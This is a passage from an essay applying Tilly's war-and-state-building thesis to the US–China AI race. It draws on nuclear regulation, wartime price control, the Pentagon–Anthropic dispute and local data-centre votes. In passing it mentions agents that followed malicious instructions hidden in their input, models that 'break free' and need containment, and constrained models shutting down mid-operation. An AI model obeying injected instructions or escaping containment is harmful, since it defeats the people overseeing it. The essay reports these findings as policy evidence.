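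The annual spending bills show the same preference more clearly. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* summary describes the whole bill as a $670 million reduction that still invests in efforts to counter "Communist China". Although legislators wanted to shrink the government, the bill would nearly double the budget of BIS, which acts against China. It would also cut NIST's research funding by $119 million, almost 12 times what CAISI receives. The cut would not necessarily fall on CAISI, but it would make it harder for NIST to lend the centre staff or equipment.

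This fits Tilly's rule that the organizations a state is left with depend on the activities it pursued. Slowing China down in the AI race requires people who can stop chips from reaching it. It would require people who test American models only if leaders came to see unsafe models as a weakness in the race.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress made one agency responsible for both the nuclear arms race and the regulation of nuclear power. It created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and in its early years the commission mainly made material for nuclear weapons. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and told the commission to encourage the new industry while protecting the public from it.

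Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one reason the United States hurried to develop nuclear power. In 1953 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that countries short of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race for nuclear power. The commission subsidised research and helped companies build their first reactors. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million, most of which the government would have paid.

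Between 1965 and 1970 the regulators' staff grew by about 50 per cent, while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. The average construction permit took about a year to process in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970. Critics also accused the commission of playing down doubts, shared by some of its own experts, about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

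In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and weapons work to another agency. Rivalry did lead to a separate regulator, but only 28 years after the commission was founded and 20 years after the law that opened the industry to private companies. The pressure for the split came mainly from inside the country, including from environmental groups, the courts, and politicians who wanted faster licensing because of an energy crisis.

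The weapons programme did give the later regulator a source of expert staff. By the 1970s the government employed many people who understood reactors, because it had been building them since the Second World War. An AI race led by private companies would give the state fewer experts to transfer to a regulator, because most of them already work for the developers.

Moving CAISI's work closer to the White House could recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest. Three of the centre's senior officials were to move to the White House and report to the heads of its science and cybersecurity offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people quoted by ABC News hope this will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Others worry that officials could alter or suppress its findings to help the technology industry.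 Both could be right, since the commission had plenty of money and attention despite its conflict of interest.

### Wartime price control

During the Second World War, the United States quickly built an enormous regulator. The Office of Price Administration set maximum prices and rents and rationed goods such as sugar, meat and petrol. At its peak it had more than 200,000 volunteers on local boards and around 60,000 paid employees, about 20 times as many employees as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has now.

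Its history supports part of the argument about AI. A grave threat gave the government a reason to regulate its own companies, and the regulator had the staff and legal power to do it. Shoppers helped by reporting stores that overcharged.

Manufacturers and farmers campaigned against price control after the war, and Congress let the law lapse at the end of June 1946. Congress passed a weaker version a few weeks later, but President Truman ended most controls in November, after his party lost the midterm elections. The price control office closed in 1947. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent during 1946, so the controls had been holding back a good deal of inflation, though some of the rise would have come whenever they ended.

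Wartime withholding of income tax outlasted the war because governments of both parties needed the money. Price control ended because it imposed costs on powerful groups and had lost its main justification. The ratchet effect seems to be stronger for taxes than for rules, at least for rules that voters accepted only because of the war.

Some of the knowledge survived, and during the Korean War the government set up a new price office in early 1951, which closed in 1953. An AI regulator created because of the race could likewise be large while leaders feared China and close after an agreement with Beijing, even though American models would be as dangerous as before. A regulator with its own statute and fees would be harder to close, because it would not need lawmakers to approve its funding every year.

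### The race as an argument against regulation

In Washington, people have used the race mostly to argue for fewer rules. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order said the country was racing against its adversaries and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

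A bipartisan House draft would both override state AI laws for three years and put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), covers CAISI near the beginning, under the governance of the most advanced AI.

Whether this would increase regulation depends on what replaces the state laws. States such as California can penalise a developer that breaks their rules, while CAISI can only ask to test its models. The draft also has safety provisions for advanced models. If Congress kept those provisions and gave someone the means to enforce them, a single federal system could be stronger than fifty different ones. If Congress dropped them, developers would face less regulation than they do now, even with a larger CAISI.

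Warnings about AI have not been enough to get Congress to act either. In September 2026 some House Democrats asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). That month the president asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply.

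### How security fears lead to testing

People who want AI tested can also use the race as an argument. Officials who worry about a rival want to know what its models can do, and CAISI has tested several Chinese ones. In 2025 it reported that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. The same tests would work just as well on American models, so a government that pays for a laboratory to examine foreign AI gets much of what it needs to examine domestic AI.

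American models can also endanger the United States if its adversaries steal or misuse them. A government might require developers to protect their model weights, or to test whether a model would help someone attack the power grid, and could defend both rules as part of winning the arms race. Such rules would cover only some of the harm AI can do, because rivalry with a foreign country gives nobody a reason to check whether a chatbot is bad for teenagers or whether a hiring program rejects older applicants.

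Much of the recent pressure for stricter rules has come from accidents and security failures rather than fear of China. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add requirements on containing AI systems to the pending FRONTIER Act. An accident at home may do more for AI oversight than fear of a rival, as with nuclear power after Three Mile Island.

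Visible failures at home can also lead governments to seek more money quickly. On 12 November 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. The next day a nationwide stop grounded aircraft, and by 17 November the request had grown to $50.1 billion, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Congress has not approved the request, and the stop may not have been the only reason it grew. But the $20 billion increase in those five days was about 90 times the increase BIS wants for all of 2027.

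### What the public makes of the race

If talk of a race makes voters less willing to regulate AI, a perceived race would weaken regulators even as it raised government revenue. Survey experiments could test this, but the best-known one asked about something else. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. Some respondents read a nationalist argument for staying ahead of China in AI, some a passage about the risks of an arms race, and some an appeal to common humanity, while a control group read none of these.

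All the participants then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. On average they leaned towards agreeing with both. People evidently don't see competition and restraint as complete opposites, so a government could pursue the race and still regulate its own developers. But the experiment did not cover rules for American companies or taxes to pay for enforcing them, and it took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

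Researchers could test this more directly by showing half of a sample a news story about China catching up and the other half a story about AI that did not mention China. Both groups would then say whether developers should have to pass a safety test before releasing a model, and whether they would accept higher taxes or prices to pay for the testers. The questions should be separate because the race could make people more willing to pay for government but less willing to let it slow companies down.

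## What governments might have to concede in return for support

A government that cannot compete in an AI race alone has to ask others for help, and they can set conditions. Tilly argued that when ordinary people strongly resisted what European rulers demanded for war, the rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal. These concessions then limited how later rulers could fight and raise money. Governments could likewise concede oversight of AI in return for cooperation, even if the race never produced surplus revenue for a regulator.

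Tilly thought resistance achieved the most when part of the ruling class joined it. Because so many of the gentry mobilised against Charles I, the English Revolution changed political institutions far more than any Tudor rebellion had. Tilly wrote that making concessions in return for support eventually left European rulers vulnerable "to courts, to assemblies, to withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise".

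Charles's reign also shows how easily a ruler could take back a concession. In 1628 he needed money for wars against Spain and France, and Parliament granted it after he accepted the Petition of Right, which ruled out taxation without Parliament's consent. He dissolved Parliament the next year and governed without one for eleven years, but kept collecting customs duties that Parliament had not approved.

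### What the argument requires

Applied to AI, the argument has three premises:

1. The state needs something from a group in order to compete.
2. The group can withhold it.
3. The group wants oversight of AI.

How much a group can gain by withholding something from the state depends on the state's alternatives. Suppose two companies charge an army the same price for their AI models, and the army values the first company's model at $500 million a year and the second's at $450 million. By threatening to leave, the first company can win concessions that cost the army at most $50 million a year, however badly the army needs AI.

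The third premise is also harder to meet than it looks, because a group can usually win only a few of the concessions it wants and may prefer money or cheaper electricity to oversight.

| Group | What the race needs from it | How it could withhold this | What it has mostly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Models and technical help | Refuse a contract or a particular use | Contracts and lighter rules, but also limits on military use in Anthropic's case |
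| Investors | Money for chips and data centres | Invest in something else | Profits and reliable accounts |
| Skilled staff | Research and engineering | Resign or refuse a project | Good pay, and sometimes limits on military work |
| Communities | Land, water and electricity | Change zoning rules or vote for a ban | Lower bills, less pollution and local control |
| Voters | Taxes and political support | Elect the other side | Mostly a lower cost of living |

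### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest test so far is the dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which supplied the military with its Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

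Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first moves against Anthropic, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports.

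Anthropic did better in court, though not consistently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its views and had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on its products and an order that stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. But her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

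On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

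The Pentagon conceded nothing on the two disputed uses because it could get AI from suppliers other than Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers by 10 September. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, so other suppliers have probably learned that refusing is expensive. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse if all the leading developers had insisted on the same limits, but competitors who jointly refuse a customer risk breaking antitrust law.

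The government had made this concession before. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in a Noah Smith commentary republished by Asia Times, points out that the Biden administration accepted Anthropic's limits, and so did the Trump administration until it changed its mind. Like the Petition of Right, the contract bound the government only while the government was willing to honour it.

Some commentators think the government was right not to bargain. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, rather than Anthropic's unelected chief executive. Smith agrees because he thinks no state can let a private company control a weapon as powerful as a nuclear bomb. Ball accepts that companies probably shouldn't set limits on military use, but says the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract. He argues that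 the Pentagon put everyone's private property at risk by threatening the rest of Anthropic's business.

In Tilly's terms, Thompson and Smith are describing state making. The Pentagon punished one developer while signing a contract with its main competitor, which is much like how kings treated their magnates. If governments come to see AI companies mainly as rivals for power, they may bring the companies under control without giving anyone else more say. Thompson's argument still leaves room for oversight, since Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law.

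### States that buy their strength

The client states Tilly described got weapons and training from the United States or the Soviet Union in return for commodities or an alliance, so they did not have to bargain with their own populations for military resources. Tilly argued that this made their armies far more powerful than any other organisation in the country and gave them strong incentives to seize power.

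A government that buys AI from a few companies is in a partly similar position. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract records that show close ties between the US military and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If their models take over work that analysts and soldiers now do, the military can become stronger without winning the cooperation of more citizens. The military also depends on these companies to explain what it has bought. Government lawyers told Judge Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware.

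But the American government has far more power over its suppliers than a client state had over Moscow. It can tax them, regulate them, and take them to court. They can also sue the government, as Anthropic did. Congress has to approve the money the Pentagon pays them, which gives voters' representatives some control over what the Pentagon buys.

Even so, buying from domestic companies doesn't replace the bargain with the population that Tilly thought the client states lacked. Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were negotiating over the surveillance of Americans, but the Americans concerned took no part. A deal between an official and a supplier protects other people only if one of them happens to want what those people want.

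The comparison is stronger for countries that buy their AI from the United States or China. A government whose police relied on a foreign model would have little influence over how the developer trained it, and could lose access if the developer's government changed its export rules. The buying government could also use the model to watch its citizens without recruiting many of them as informers.

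A state that depends on software it cannot inspect has its own reason to want oversight. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules that would require the military to let human operators supervise and stop autonomous weapons, to record how the systems select targets, and to log failures and near misses. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but its protections for Americans against surveillance are less specific than those in some rival proposals.

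The dispute with Anthropic may have contributed to these rules, but some of the ideas go back to 2023. The committee also urged the Pentagon to use such weapons as much as possible, and the Pentagon has asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would test them. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. Neither the draft nor the bill had become law by early December.

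Companies have also offered concessions. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that developers were suggesting safety measures to the White House to keep their federal contracts. A government that is a large customer can therefore obtain some oversight without a tax or a regulator, although that oversight will mostly cover the risks that worry it as a customer.

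### Staff and investors

Skilled staff have more leverage than most workers because they are hard to replace. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

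Staff don't always use their leverage to get more oversight. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which was supposed to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The employees had used their leverage to overrule the body that oversaw the company.

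Investors are the closest equivalent to the merchants who lent to Francis I, because they provide most of the money for the AI race. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien used a formal model to show that a ruler who wants revenue concedes more to people who can move their assets out of reach. Investors can readily do this, but they have mostly wanted lower taxes and higher profits.

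Investors may want more oversight once they can buy shares in AI developers directly. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires companies that do so to disclose important risks to their business. That would help the public where an AI accident would also hurt the share price. It would do less about harms to other people, such as when a model makes it easier for governments to track dissidents.

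### Towns that refuse data centres

Local opposition to data centres has been much more successful than Anthropic's refusal. On 3 November 2026 opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Williams 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Ten cities and villages in Ohio changed their charters to restrict large data centres, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

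These communities have the legal power to refuse the data centres that the AI race needs. But overseeing AI models was not their main concern. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) emphasises electricity costs and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Companies have offered concessions on the same subjects. In January 2026, for example, Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and to stop asking towns to reduce its property taxes.

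Bans in some towns also strengthen the bargaining position of towns that still allow data centres. Suppose a company would have to spend $80 million more to build at its next-best site than in its preferred town. The preferred town can demand concessions worth up to about $80 million before the company leaves. If nearby towns ban data centres and the next-best site now costs $300 million more, the preferred town can demand up to about $300 million. The towns with bans get what they voted for, but they can no longer offer a site in exchange for other rules.

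A temporary pause is closer to what Tilly described, because it withholds cooperation until the government acts. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. None has taken office yet, so it is too early to say what they will obtain.

The restrictions they have in mind mainly concern electricity, water and land. A state could also require data centres to report their largest users of computing power, but only if it wanted that information. Legislatures can often override local zoning, and the federal government can offer its own land to developers that towns turn away.

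### What voters have won

Voters can have wider influence than towns because they elect the people who write the rules. In Georgia, where higher electricity bills had become an election issue, Democrats won a third seat on the five-member commission that regulates utilities and took control of it for the first time since 1996. Leading the Future, a network of political groups aligned with the AI industry, spent millions of dollars on races around the country, but Ruddock says the spending achieved little.

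Ruddock also warns that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election, and many voters were thinking mainly about the cost of groceries and petrol. The results are therefore better evidence that politicians can safely oppose data centres than that voters have demanded AI regulation. Some winners want to go further. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's senator-elect, supports federal regulation of the data-centre industry.

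Opposition to the race might increase taxation more than the race itself has. James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion in revenue. As a US senator he will have no vote on a state tax, but the legislature could adopt his proposal. Legislators would then be taxing the companies because voters resented their special treatment, without appealing to the danger from China.

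Tilly's point about alliances may explain why these conflicts have not yet produced a larger bargain. Anthropic and the opponents of data centres have both challenged powerful interests, but they make poor allies because Anthropic needs many more data centres. A stronger coalition would need a shared demand, such as independent testing of models used by the police.

### If the state needs its citizens less

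AI may weaken the leverage behind all these bargains. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's taxes, government work and military service. If AI did most of this work, and profits from AI provided most of the revenue, governments would have less reason to respond to people's demands. This could happen as individual ministries and companies replaced people with cheaper or better machines, without a coup or a rebellion by AI systems.

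Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse". A government funded by oil can neglect its people's education and demands because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that rely on AI for labour to have similarly weak incentives to invest in people. They recommend spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before this happens.

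Tilly argued that war made European rulers more dependent on the people who paid and fought for them. An AI race would then have the opposite effect, because it would reward governments for replacing their taxpayers and soldiers as quickly as they could.

That point is still some way off, since the American government gets most of its tax revenue from people's work. If citizens' leverage is going to decline, they have a reason to seek lasting concessions now. Norway's history suggests that the order of events matters. It was already a democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

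The evidence for the resource curse is also mixed. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appeared from the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, the political effect of AI profits depends largely on who receives them. A government that owned large stakes in the developers would be closer to an oil state than one that had to tax them, unless the law required the dividends to be paid directly to citizens.

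People can also have political power without doing paid work. Retired Americans vote in large numbers, and Congress rarely dares to cut their pensions. But an election removes a government only if the losers leave office, which depends partly on whether officials and soldiers would refuse to help them stay. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore more worrying when applied to the army and the police than when applied to taxes.

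Of the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey an order to fire on a crowd, and AI surveillance could replace many of the people a government needs to watch its opponents. The Senate committee's draft would require commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. A few officers supervising thousands of drones could probably satisfy that rule, but far fewer people could then refuse an order.
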